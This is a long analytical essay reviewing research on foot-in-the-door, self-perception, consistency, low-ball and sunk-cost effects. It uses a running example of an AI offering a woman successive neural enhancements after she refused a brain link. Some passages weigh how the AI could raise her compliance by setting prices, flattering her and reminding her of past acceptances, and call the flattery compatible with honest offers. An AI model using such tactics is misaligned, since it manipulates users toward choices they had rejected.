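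She also learns more from the first step than a donor does, since someone who signs a petition learns almost nothing about whether a monthly donation would be money well spent. Her experience with the headband could make a sequence of enhancements more effective than a pair of charity requests, or less effective if the headband gave her headaches. Companies offer free trials because trying a product can similarly persuade people to buy it.

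The people in the experiments also differ from Ana. Some of those who would refuse the target request are close to agreeing, and giving a signature first might persuade them. On average, the tactic wins over fewer than one in five of the people who would otherwise refuse, and Ana is unlikely to be one of them because she has already rejected the link. Reviews that combine everyone who was asked can't show how the tactic affects people who had already made up their minds.

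Another large gap in the evidence is that the experiments cover only short periods. Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments in which both requests came in a single session, because events in between could confound the results. In the experiments described here that had a delay, the second request came one day to two weeks after the first. They do not show whether the influence of agreeing to a small request lasts for years, as it would have to between the headband and the link, or whether each new acceptance renews it.

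A direct test would recruit people who had said they did not want a machine to take part in their thinking, and assign them at random. One group would be offered the link on the first day, and another only after the headband, the drug, the stimulator and the implant. A third group would learn as much about the AI's reliability without accepting anything, perhaps by following other users' experiences. If the third group accepted the link as often as the people who had gone through all four steps, information would be enough to explain the sequence's effect. If it accepted the link less often, something about having said yes, or about living with the devices and the drug, would have to explain the rest.

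## How a first yes changes a person's view of herself

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory offers an explanation for the change in self-image that Freedman and Fraser suspected. Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes the way they work out anyone else's, by looking at what the person did and asking why. Someone might conclude that a colleague likes jazz because he goes to a jazz club every Friday. The colleague may reach the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence.

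A woman signs the landmine petition without being paid or threatened. She sees no obvious outside cause for signing, so she attributes it to her own attitudes and concludes that she must care about landmines or be someone who supports good causes. When the charity later writes to ask for a monthly donation, only giving fits this view of herself.

Bem thought that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour mainly when their feelings are weak or unclear. A woman whose brother died in a minefield doesn't need to infer what she thinks from the fact that she signed. The inference can also be wrong. Another woman might sign because it is quicker than explaining why she won't, and if she forgets that, she will wrongly conclude that she was concerned about the issue.

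### Stronger and weaker evidence about oneself

Spending an afternoon collecting signatures for a landmine petition is stronger evidence of a person's attitude than signing it, which takes ten seconds and is compatible with almost any view. If people infer their attitudes from what they do, they should be more likely to agree to a later request when the first was more involving, and when they carried it out rather than only agreed to it. The averages in Burger's 1999 review fit both predictions. The two comparisons draw on different experiments, so their control groups differ.

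| What Burger compared | Control group | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How involving the initial request was | 27.9% | 35.8% (low involvement) | 44.0% (high involvement) |
| Whether people did the task | 20.5% | 24.4% (only agreed) | 31.5% (did it) |

A highly involving request added about 16 points, twice as much as a less involving one. Doing the task added 11 points, while agreeing to it added only four. But someone who spends longer on a task also spends longer with the requester and learns more about the cause, so other processes could produce the same pattern.

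Dillard and colleagues looked for the link between effort and success that self-perception theory predicts but did not find it, and they concluded that the theory was seriously flawed.

Part of the reason may be that demanding requests put people off, and someone who refuses one may also conclude that she isn't especially helpful. In the evidence that Burger reviewed, which includes an experiment by Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham (1975), 24.4% of people who had refused a large first request agreed to the target request, compared with 37.5% of people in control groups. Some of this gap may exist because people who turn down one request tend to turn down others anyway, but this effect is small when the first request is so large that almost everybody refuses it.

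The door-in-the-face tactic also begins with a refusal, yet it raises compliance, perhaps because the requester's concession outweighs any change in how the person sees herself. If so, the refusal would make her less likely to comply once the concession's influence fades.

A made-up example shows how refusals could hide a real effect of effort. Suppose 90% of people accept a small initial request, and accepting it makes them ten points more likely to grant the target request. Only 60% accept a more demanding one, but it makes them 20 points more likely. In both cases, refusing lowers later compliance by 13 points, about the gap in Burger's figures. The net gains across everyone asked are:

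small request: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 13 = 7.7 points

demanding request: 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 13 = 6.8 points

The demanding request changes each person who accepts it twice as much as the easier one does, but its total effect is smaller because fewer than half as many people accept it. Experiments count everyone who received the first request, including those who refused, so a review could find no link between how much effort that request took and how often people agreed to the second, even if the theory were right.

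This defence does not cover the difference between doing a task and agreeing to it, since everyone in that comparison has said yes. James Dillard, who had worked on the 1984 review, tested that difference in a field study, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990). He asked people to help address envelopes for an environmental organisation. One to three weeks later, someone else asked some of them about their attitudes to protecting the environment, and asked others to spend several hours building a hiking trail. People who had agreed to help with the envelopes had more favourable attitudes than the control group and were more willing to work on the trail. But neither the size of the first request nor whether people had carried it out affected attitudes or compliance. Dillard concluded that people may well infer something about themselves from saying yes, but not in the way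 strict self-perception theory describes, where doing more should lead to a stronger inference.

A person's view of herself may depend more on her willingness to help than on how much help she gives. In an experiment Dolinski published in 2000, a young man stopped passers-by in a Polish city and asked the way to a street that did not exist. Most people thought for a moment and said they didn't know. About a hundred metres further on, a young woman asked them to watch her heavy bag for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had tried to give directions, 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people who had met only the woman. Someone who tries to help can conclude that she is helpful even if she accomplishes nothing.

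### Payment and other outside causes

A more distinctive prediction of self-perception theory is that the foot-in-the-door effect should shrink or vanish when an obvious outside cause explains the first yes, because the person's attitudes are then not needed to explain it.

Seymour Uranowitz tested this in 1975 by asking women in supermarkets to guard his shopping bag. He told some of them that he had lost his wallet, a good reason to ask a stranger for help, and told others that he had lost a dollar bill. After he had come back, thanked them and left, another experimenter walked past and dropped a parcel. Of the women who had guarded the bag over a lost dollar, 80% told her about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had guarded it over a lost wallet and 35% of women who had not been asked to guard anything. All the guards had done the same favour, so practice at helping cannot explain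 the gap between the two groups, but the theory can. Anyone would help a man who had lost his wallet, but a woman who guards a bag over a lost dollar has to find the reason in herself.

A social norm can also give people an outside reason for saying yes. Dolinski cites an experiment by William DeJong and Lawrence Musilli in which the tactic worked less well when the person making the first request had a disability. People could attribute their agreement to the norm of helping people with disabilities.

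Payment is the simplest outside cause. In Zuckerman's telephone experiment, people who had been offered money agreed to the later interview less often than the control group did. The theory explains why payment would prevent an increase in agreement more easily than why it would cause a decrease, because if payment only blocks the inference, paid people should behave like the control group. They may instead have concluded that they do this sort of thing for money, which would make them less willing to do an unpaid interview.

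Comparing children of different ages also tests the theory, because young children find it hard to reason from "I helped before" to "I'm someone who helps". Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) gave children six coupons to exchange for toys, then asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with toys or sort coloured paper for sick children in hospital. The earlier request had no effect at ages five and six, a hint of an effect at seven and eight, and a clear effect at ten and eleven. The theory predicts this pattern, although older children may also care more about looking consistent to adults.

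### Measuring the change in self-view

In all these experiments, the change in self-view is inferred from the initial request and the response to the target request. A more direct test is to ask people, after the initial request, how they see themselves, and then check whether those whose view has changed are the ones who grant the target request.

Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, carried out this test twice. They asked participants to spend five or ten minutes helping to prepare a psychology experiment, had them rate their own helpfulness, and then asked them to take part in a time-consuming study. Much as the theory predicts, the ratings rose when the small favour brought approval and fell when participants learned that everybody else was doing it too, which made it poor evidence of anything special about themselves.

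But the changed ratings did not predict who would agree to the target request. Small favours raised both self-rated helpfulness and compliance, but apparently in different people. Before the experiment began, the women had thought of themselves as more helpful than the men had, and this older difference did predict compliance. People seem to have acted on a view of themselves they had held for years, not on one they had formed a few minutes earlier. Failing to find a link is weaker evidence than finding one, because a questionnaire measures self-views crudely and can miss changes that matter. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the theory, which holds that the first favour increases compliance by changing how people see themselves.

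Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, asked people to sign a petition about homelessness, paid some of them $1 for signing, and told others that they were helpful. To disguise the request, according to Dolinski, a member of the research team posed as another participant and brought up the cause while the experimenter was out of the room, supposedly fetching forgotten materials. The experimenter returned with several questionnaires, one of which measured altruism. Two days later, a different person phoned the participants and asked for help with a food drive.

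The people who had earned a dollar saw themselves as less altruistic than the unpaid signers and volunteered less often. Those the researchers had called helpful saw themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often. Burger and Caldwell also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference in volunteering went along with differences in self-ratings. The result supported the theory, but the researchers could randomly assign only the dollar and the label, not the self-ratings. Someone who had always thought of herself as altruistic would rate herself higher and be readier to volunteer, whatever effect the petition had on her.

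The questionnaire may be part of the cause. Dolinski, who knew of no other study that had shown both halves of the process, points out that a form about altruism makes people examine themselves when they otherwise might not. Someone who signs a petition and then leaves to catch a bus may draw no conclusion about herself. Researchers could test this by giving the form to only half the participants and comparing how often each group volunteers.

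In a field study without a questionnaire, *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, Robert Kraut (1973) had some donors told they were charitable and some refusers told they were uncharitable. When a canvasser for a second charity came later, the labelled donors gave more than other donors, and the labelled refusers gave less than other refusers. Both results fit the theory. But Kraut thought a label might also change what people expect to happen when they give, and someone praised for one donation may simply hope for more praise.

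Other studies find that the process works only in some people. Comello, Myrick and Raphiou (2016), in *A health fundraising experiment using the “foot-in-the-door” technique*, ran a real appeal for a cancer-awareness organisation. The small request made people think of themselves as supporters of the cause, but it raised donations only among those who worried more and did not strongly prefer consistency.

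Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-concept clarity and the foot-in-the-door procedure*, found that the tactic worked on people with a clear idea of who they were. Among people without a clear idea, a small first request lowered agreement to the larger request. Self-ratings in another of their experiments followed the same pattern, which they took as support for Bem's self-perception theory. This support is awkward, because under that theory people with little else to go on should rely most on what they have just done. Perhaps people with a vague idea of themselves don't hold on to a new conclusion about themselves for long, which would explain why the tactic failed with them but not why it lowered their agreement.

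A first yes may also change how a person sees helping rather than how she sees herself. Robert Rittle (1981) arranged for people on their way into a laboratory to meet a child struggling with a vending machine, and nearly all of them helped. Afterwards, their ratings of their own altruism were hardly higher than a control group's, but they were less inclined to think that helping a stranger leads to trouble. This lesson was probably correct. Critics reply that most of them helped without being asked, so the study did not quite test foot-in-the-door.

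Gamian-Wilk (2017) defends the theory in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, arguing that a changed self-image can raise compliance, but also that the data point to two separate foot-in-the-door strategies that work through different processes. This account is easier to support than a single explanation for every case. The experiments give good evidence that a small favour can change what people say about themselves, but much weaker evidence that this change makes them agree later.

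### A dozen requests a day

Even if agreeing to a small request changes a person's view of herself, it is unclear how the change could last until the next request. The two requests in foot-in-the-door experiments are 4.4 days apart on average. Dolinski argues that the theory treats people as though nobody else asked them for anything during those days.

To find out how often people receive requests, he had 12 women at his university keep a diary for four days. They recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day, from telling someone the time to lending lecture notes, and granted 76% of them. The diary was a nuisance to keep, so in a second study six women and six men texted him each time someone made a request of them, "Y" if they agreed and "N" if they refused. They received an average of 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%.

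At those rates, someone in a typical experiment would receive between 40 and 50 other requests before the target request, and refuse between 10 and 20 of them. If people kept a running tally, one extra yes would raise the share they had granted by less than a percentage point. It is hard to see how such a small change could add 13 points to compliance. Their view of themselves would also have to change back and forth several times a day, but research finds that self-image is fairly stable.

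Twenty-four students are a small and unusual sample, but the problem would remain even if the numbers were halved. Dolinski overstates one part of it when he says that the theory assumes the control group either receives no requests during the gap or refuses them all. Random assignment makes that assumption unnecessary, because both groups receive about the same requests from other people, and the experimental group receives one more. Everyday requests dilute the effect of the extra one without cancelling it, but this doesn't explain why the effect isn't diluted almost to nothing.

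The theory can still hold if some acts change a person's view of herself much more than others. People who tell a stranger the time don't usually wonder why they did it, but a strange request might make them wonder. WGBH's *Tie My Shoes, Please* (2012) reports later experiments in which Dolinski found that highly unusual first requests made people more likely to comply with the next one. Such wondering helps to explain why unusual requests work, but not why answering a few questions about soap worked in 1966.

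Dolinski has also suggested that people draw the inference later, when they hear the large request. They grant the small request automatically, but the large one makes them stop and search their memory for something similar, and they find the earlier yes. Only that memory has to last through the days between the requests. But people could just as well remember someone else's request. Nine of the 12 women who kept diaries had been asked to fill in a questionnaire or survey at least once in four days, so a researcher's survey would not have been the only one they could recall. The lawn sign study is also hard to explain this way, because signing a petition about California's beauty made people more likely to agree two weeks later to a request that hardly resembled it.

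### Ana's first two acceptances

Ana's yeses would not have this competition. People ask her for the time and for small loans, but hardly anyone offers her a device or drug to improve her abilities. If she looks back when the third offer comes, she will find almost no similar acts besides accepting the headband and the drug.

What she concludes from accepting the headband and the memory drug depends on what else could explain those choices. If she was sleeping badly, she can infer from accepting the headband only that she wanted to sleep. She can infer more from accepting the drug, because she had no trouble with her memory. The two products also have little in common except that both are improvements the AI offered, so if she looks for one attitude behind both choices, she might decide that she is someone who likes to improve herself. Self-perception theory does not limit this process to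 seeing oneself as helpful. Dillard and Hale (1992), in *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques*, found that a good cause raised compliance in general but made no detectable difference to how the tactic worked, contrary to the 1984 review.

Ana may be right that she is an enthusiast for enhancement, but her two acceptances are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is one. If 90% of enthusiasts and 60% of other people would accept the headband, her first yes should raise that probability to 60%. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of others would accept the drug, her second yes should raise it to 75%. These figures apply only if the offers weren't selected for Ana. If the AI chose them because it predicted that she would accept, she would probably have said yes to both whether or not she was an enthusiast, and the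 probability should stay close to 50%. Ana doesn't know how the AI chose the offers, so she may treat her acceptances as evidence about her character even if they mostly reflect the AI's skill at prediction.

The inference can also create an attitude that the person didn't have before. Ana may never have had an opinion about memory drugs until she took one. If taking it leads her to think of herself as someone who approves of them, and she goes on thinking so, she isn't wrong about her earlier view, because she had none.

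A discount would weaken the process. If the headband had been free, Ana could tell herself that she took it because it cost nothing, and a single dollar was enough to lower self-rated altruism in the petition experiment. An AI that relied on self-perception would therefore do better to charge her the full price, if she would still pay it. More people accept a discounted offer, but each buyer infers less about herself from accepting. A temporary discount might even backfire. If Ana concludes that she tries these things when they are cheap, she has a reason to refuse the drug at full price, much as Zuckerman's paid volunteers refused an unpaid interview.

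Praise would have the opposite effect. When the AI delivers the drug, it could remark that Ana is clearly a person who takes charge of her own mind. Judging by the labelling experiments, this might change her view of herself more than the drug does. The offers could remain honest even if the remark were flattery, because it isn't part of the terms, risks or effects of any offer.

Self-perception should have the least influence on Ana's decision about the link, because she already knows what she thinks about it and doesn't need to infer her view from having accepted a headband. Her refusal doesn't clearly cover the stimulator or the implant, and she may have no settled feeling about either, so she is most likely to infer her view of those offers from what she has already done.

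## Consistency, commitment and sunk costs

Suppose a woman pays for a ten-week evening class and finds after five weeks that she dislikes it. She might still go to the sixth class because she doesn't want to be someone who gives up, because she told the teacher she would be there, or because she doesn't want to waste the fee. Psychologists call these motives consistency, commitment and the sunk-cost effect. Any of them could keep Ana accepting offers, but removing one may leave the others in place. If the teacher released the woman from her promise, she might still go to avoid wasting the fee.

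Writers on foot-in-the-door often conflate these motives. Isenberg and Brauer attribute the tactic's effect both to a sense of commitment to an attitude and to a desire to stay consistent with it. In *The gentle science of persuasion, part four* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2007), Robert Cialdini starts from people's liking for consistency and moves straight to self-perception, the way a small act changes how they see themselves. But someone can want to be consistent without believing anything new about herself, because she only has to remember saying yes and feel uncomfortable about saying no.

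### Wanting to be consistent

In 1995 Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published a scale that measures how much a person cares about consistency. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements about being consistent, appearing consistent to others, and wanting other people to be consistent. The overall score therefore doesn't distinguish someone who minds contradicting herself in private from someone who only minds when others notice.

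The three researchers then tested the foot-in-the-door tactic on people who had filled in the scale. A caller asked some of them to spend 60 seconds answering three questions about television, and then asked them to complete a 50-item questionnaire. The control group was asked only to complete the questionnaire.

| Preference for consistency | Control group | After the television questions |
|---|---|---|
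| Low | 49 of 69 (71%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |
| High | 27 of 54 (50%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

The numbers are weak evidence for the usual reading, which is that the tactic works only on people who value consistency. Chance would produce the 16-point gain among high scorers about one time in ten, and a difference this large between the effects on high and low scorers about one time in eight. The strongest result is that high scorers in the control group were much less willing than low scorers to fill in the questionnaire, perhaps because people who expect to see things through are more careful about what they take on. Answering the television questions only brought high scorers level with everyone else.

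Guadagno and colleagues found a sharper contrast in their second experiment, with 178 students. When the researchers drew attention to the students' earlier help, high scorers became more likely to agree to the larger request, and low scorers became less likely to agree than if they had never received the small one. Averaging the two groups would hide these opposite effects. However, the cancer-awareness appeal by Comello and colleagues raised donations only among people who did not strongly prefer consistency, so a person's score does not reliably predict how she will react.

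Door-to-door salesmen use consistency more directly. A salesman asks whether it is worth living healthily and whether the body needs vitamins, and after two or three yeses he offers a vitamin supplement. Refusing it seems to contradict those answers. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues tested a related method in 2013 by asking men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about food. Some of the men first answered eight questions about odd jobs, such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit. Of those whose questions drew a string of yeses, 83% took the survey, compared with 60% of those whose questions drew a string of noes and 30% of a control group that skipped the questions.

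Having assembled a storage unit doesn't commit anyone to anything about food, so the extra 23 points can't come from people wanting to be consistent with their answers. Saying yes several times may make people more likely to say yes again. If so, the effect should fade within hours, and it would matter little for Ana, whose offers are months apart.

How strongly people's past choices influence their later ones also seems to vary between cultures. *Socio-Economic Marginalization and Compliance Motivation Among Students and Freeters in Japan* describes the usual measure. People rate from 0 to 8 how likely they would be to complete a 40-minute marketing survey if they had always agreed to such requests in the past, and again if they had never agreed. Someone who answers 6 and 2 gets a self-consistency score of 4. Other participants answer the same questions about their classmates' past responses.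 When Cialdini and colleagues compared American and Polish students in 1999, the Americans were more influenced than the Poles by their own past responses, and less influenced by their classmates'.

That would fit the failure of the 1966 procedure in Poland, but not Dolinski's success there with passers-by who had tried to give directions. The measure is also flawed, because someone who has always agreed to surveys probably doesn't mind them and could sensibly predict another yes without caring about consistency.

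### Feeling bound by an agreement

Low-ball experiments are the best way to study commitment, because the person agrees to a request and then has to decide whether to go through with it after learning that it is more burdensome. Cialdini and three colleagues published the first of them in 1978. They asked students to take part in a psychology experiment and told the control group at once that it started at 7 a.m. The other students heard the time only after agreeing, and then had to confirm. In that group 19 of 34 confirmed, while nine of 29 in the control group agreed.

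Eighteen of the 19 turned up at the laboratory, compared with seven people in the control group. The 19 were much more reliable than the students who promised Foss and Dempsey they would give blood, about half of whom stayed away.

In another of the 1978 experiments, students chose between two studies. The less appealing one carried two hours of course credit instead of one, and 81% chose it. The researchers then said the extra hour was a mistake and both studies were worth one. About 60% stuck with their choice, compared with 31% of the control group who picked that study when both were worth one hour from the start. When the researchers had pressed students hard to choose it, only about 41% stuck with it. Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that people become committed to an action once they have freely chosen it.

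*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published studies and found that 53.7% of people agreed after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the start. This gap of 21 percentage points is close to the average gap within each study, about 22 points, so pooling the participants distorts the result little. The low-ball therefore appears to raise agreement by more than the 13 points that Burger found for foot-in-the-door, though the two reviews cover different requests.

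A large increase in cost can make the tactic fail. In one of the 19 studies, Wang and colleagues asked a control group for $2 for the American Cancer Society, and 26.3% gave it. Others agreed to a smaller sum and were then asked for the rest. When the first sum was $1.50, 40.5% gave the full $2. The rate fell to 18.9% when it was $1 and 10.8% when it was 50 cents. Each group had fewer than 40 people, but Burger and Caputo found the same tendency elsewhere. In all four studies where the low-ball failed to raise compliance, the cost had increased by at least half. People may find the new price excessive compared with the old one, or they may notice the trick and react against it.

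It is less clear what people feel bound to. In 1981, Jerry Burger and Richard Petty had students agree to take part in an experiment for course credit, then told them there would be no credit and asked again. When the same researcher asked again, 11 of 20 agreed. When a different one asked, three of 20 did, slightly fewer than the four of 20 in the control group. The students seem to have felt obliged to the person they had said yes to rather than to the experiment.

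Burger and Petty also asked students to hang a poster for a multiple sclerosis charity on their doors. Some received the poster at once, while others agreed and were then told that the visitor had run out. When the charity asked for volunteers a few minutes later, the first agreement raised compliance only if the same visitor asked and the student had not received a poster, which left the promise unfulfilled.

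Worry about making a bad impression could produce much of this too. In two experiments by Burger and Cornelius, students were less likely to accept the worse terms if the requester interrupted them before they could say yes aloud. Konrad Maj, a Polish psychologist, found in 2002 that apologising also makes a difference. A bookseller offered students study materials for $15, then came back and said the price was really $20. When he apologised for the mistake, 62.5% still bought them, compared with just under 25% when he didn't apologise and about 34% of students who heard the true price at the start.

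A low-ball withholds a drawback until the person has agreed. The volunteers agreed to take part in an experiment before learning that it started at 7 a.m., which would have put many of them off. Foot-in-the-door can avoid this, but only if the offers are really separate. If the AI knew that Ana's stimulator would stop working after a year unless she had an implant fitted, and told her only once she had come to rely on it, the offer of the stimulator would be a low-ball.

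### Money, time and effort already spent

Past spending can influence a person's decision even when she has made no promise. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot recover. According to standard economics, it should not affect what she does next, because it is gone whichever option she chooses.

Barry Staw gave the best-known demonstration in 1976. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports that business students who felt responsible for a decision that had lost money later put more into the same option than students whose decision had done well. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, although it does not require a promise. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations besides the money itself, including feeling accountable for the original choice and believing that the project is nearly finished.

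Arkes and Blumer looked for the effect in a real purchase. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at a university theatre to pay the normal $15 price, get $2 off or get $7 off. The buyers had already said they wanted a ticket, so the discount could not affect who bought one. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays there was no reliable difference, so any effect of the price was gone within about six months.

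The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Arkes and Blumer counted only differences in the direction they expected. If differences in either direction are counted, chance would produce gaps at least this large about one time in thirteen. The price had no significant effect over the season as a whole.

Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires gave larger effects. In one, students imagined running an airline that had spent most of $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last million to finish. When nothing had been spent and an employee suggested building such a plane for a million dollars, only ten of 60 would do it. But the million completed a $10 million plane in the first case and bought only a $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer reran the second case at $10 million,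 and again only ten of 60 agreed, but that plane required ten times as much new spending. Part of the gap could therefore reflect a better bargain rather than a reluctance to write off losses.

Another questionnaire has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another they would enjoy more, then discovered that both were on the same weekend. More than half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. Sunk cost may not explain this, because 44 of 86 other students also chose the $100 trip when they imagined winning their choice of trip in a radio contest and paying for neither. Many of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though they were told they would enjoy the $50 trip more.

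Arkes and Blumer explain the sunk cost effect by a wish not to seem wasteful. They asked students to imagine having cooked two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one.

Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three of Arkes's later studies with 659 people. Two again found that people avoid waste, but with effects roughly 60% and 40% as large as the originals. The third was inconclusive. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated work by Dilip Soman with 821 people and again found that time and money already spent have different effects. In Soman's original work, time had the weaker effect. Bogdanov (2026) found that when continuing would take a good deal more work, people were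 more likely to continue if they had already made a larger effort.

Past spending can also discourage people from spending more. In a scenario from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, someone arrives at a theatre and finds that she has lost either a $10 note or a $10 ticket. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* reports that 90% of people would buy a ticket after losing the note, but only 77% would replace the lost ticket. Both losses are worth $10, but people count the lost ticket towards the cost of the play, which then seems to be $20.

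### Telling the motives apart

Three changes to a sequence of requests would help show which motive is keeping someone in it. A new person could make the next request, someone could refund what the person being asked has spent, or the requester could sincerely tell her that she is free to change her mind. The table gives the predictions.

| What keeps her going | New requester | Refund | Permission to change her mind |
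|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to be consistent in her own eyes | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Wanting to look consistent to the requester | Weaker | Little change | Weaker |
| Feeling bound to the requester | Weaker | Little change | Weaker |
| Feeling bound to carry out the action | Little change | Little change | Weaker |
| Not wanting to waste what she has spent | Little change | Weaker | Little change |

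A changed view of herself should survive all three changes, so this test can't separate self-perception from a private wish to be consistent.

Foot-in-the-door still worked when a new person made the target request, both in Freedman and Fraser's lawn sign study and in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues. The low-ball depended much more on the same person coming back. A feeling of obligation to a particular person therefore explains a good part of the low-ball, but it cannot explain most of foot-in-the-door. It may still add to foot-in-the-door's effect, since Chartrand and colleagues got more agreement after two days when the same person made the target request than when a new person did.

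The theatre discount is the nearest thing here to a refund, because the buyers were ready to pay the normal price and some got part of it back. Those who did then used fewer tickets than the others for a few months, as the sunk-cost account predicts. A later refund would be harder to interpret. If a company returns the price of a device and lets the customer keep it, she may feel she owes the company something for the gift. That would make her more likely to accept the next offer, even as removing the sunk cost made her less likely to. A fall in compliance would therefore be good evidence that past spending had mattered, but an unchanged rate would prove little, because the two effects could have cancelled out.

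Permission to change one's mind has to involve more than a chance to say no, because people who are allowed to withdraw may still feel that doing so would be rude. Maj's students could all cancel their orders, and the students in the 1978 experiments had to confirm their decisions after hearing the new terms, but the low-ball still worked. A better test would have the requester say that the earlier agreement no longer counts and that refusing would cause no trouble, then compare the answers with those of people who had the same right to refuse but heard nothing about it.

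### Ana after her third acceptance

Ana has now agreed to the headband, the drug and the stimulator and taken all three, and the AI offers her the implant. She has no agreement left to carry out, so she is closer to the students who had already hung their posters than to the 7 a.m. volunteers. If she feels bound to go on, it is probably because she thinks the AI will expect it, or because she has come to treat the offers as one project.

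Suppose a doctor who knows nothing about Ana's history with the AI offers her the same implant. If she is much less willing to accept it from the doctor, part of her willingness may have come from feeling that she owed the AI a yes or would look inconsistent to it. But the AI has also described risks to her accurately three times, which is evidence that it is reliable, and she has no such evidence about the doctor. For a fair test, the doctor would need a record that Ana trusts as much.

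A refund could make Ana more or less likely to accept the implant. Refusing the implant wastes none of her money, because the headband still improves her sleep and the drug still improves her memory, but accepting it might waste some if it makes the stimulator redundant. Arkes and Blumer described a printing company that could buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press, but when it had just spent the same amount on a press of its own, only 43 of 81 did. Ana's spending on the stimulator might similarly make her reluctant to accept the implant, and a refund would then make her more likely to accept it.

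The opposite could happen if she had spent months training the stimulator to respond to her, and only the implant could keep using those settings. Refusing the implant would then seem to waste that work, and a refund could not give her the months back.

The AI could easily tell Ana that three acceptances do not commit her to a fourth and, if true, that people often stop at this point. If she declines with relief, she had probably felt some obligation. But judging by Guadagno and colleagues, mentioning her earlier acceptances could make her more likely to accept if she values consistency and less likely if she doesn't. The AI would do better to leave them out when it tells her she is free to refuse.

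Ana's record also includes her original refusal. If she cares a great deal about consistency, that refusal should make her more likely to turn down the link, and perhaps the implant, than someone who had never ruled anything out. She may try to be consistent with whichever part of her past she has in mind when she decides. Three recent purchases are easier to remember than something she said years ago, and the AI could make them easier still to remember by mentioning them when it describes the implant.

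## Longer chains and steps that change the chooser

Nearly all the experiments described so far used two requests. Ana gets five offers, and a real enhancement programme could involve dozens if every drug, device and software update counts as a step. A longer chain might only repeat the two-step effect, or it might lead people to accept a result they would have refused if it had been offered all at once.

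To test whether gradual steps matter in themselves, researchers need two groups that face the same final request after the same number of earlier ones. The earlier requests should grow in only one group. Few studies come close to this design.

### Adding a third request

In 1981 Morton Goldman, Creason and McCall tested a "two-feet-in-the-door" technique. They made a small request, then a medium-sized one, then the target request, and reported more agreement to the target than after a single initial request. But people who receive two earlier requests have also done more for the requester and had more contact with the cause. A group that received two equally small requests would show whether the increase in size added anything.

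Dupré, Meineri and Guéguen (2014), in *Communication engageante appliquée au tri sélectif*, had people do one small act for recycling, two weakly committing acts, or two more strongly committing acts before an appeal to recycle. Six weeks later, all three groups said they were sorting their rubbish differently. The reported change was larger after two acts than after one, and larger still when the two acts were more committing. These changes were self-reported, though, and someone who has helped a recycling campaign twice may feel more pressure to claim good habits.

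### Indoctrination and Milgram's switches

Freedman and Fraser cited a much harsher example of starting small. *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), by the psychologist Edgar Schein and colleagues, describes how Chinese Communist captors pressured American prisoners in the 1950s, raising their demands step by step. The captors also controlled the prisoners' food, sleep, letters and company, and could punish a refusal. No similar group of prisoners faced the largest demand at the outset, so the history can't show how much the gradual increase contributed.

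The most famous chain of graded steps comes from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give an electric shock to a "learner" in another room whenever the learner made a mistake. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. The machine had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* reports that 65% of participants in the best-known version went up to 450 volts.

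Stephen Gilbert argued in 1981 that the small steps helped produce this result. Someone who has just given a 225-volt shock has little reason to object to 240, and refusing would suggest that the last shock was wrong too. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call the procedure a "multiple foot-in-the-door", but add that nobody had yet confirmed this reading by experiment.

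The obvious test is to tell some participants to start with a strong shock, such as 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) ran two studies of Gilbert's hypothesis in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) still list gradual escalation as only one of several explanations. They defend Milgram's view that people carrying out an authority's orders stop feeling responsible for what they do.

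Milgram varied many parts of his experiment, but the shocks rose in the same steps in every version, so his data can't show whether the gradual increase made people more likely to obey. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions with a total of 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum shock. They found eight factors that affected obedience, including how directive the experimenter was and how far away he stood.

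The differences between versions of Milgram's experiment show that small steps are not enough on their own. Grzyb and Dolinski report that an average of 54.61% of participants finished in versions where stopping meant confronting the experimenter, compared with 11.25% in versions where it didn't. When Milgram let participants choose the shock level themselves, only 2.5% chose the highest. Nobody orders Ana to accept the implant, and she can decline it without a confrontation, so her position is closer to the versions in which few people finished.

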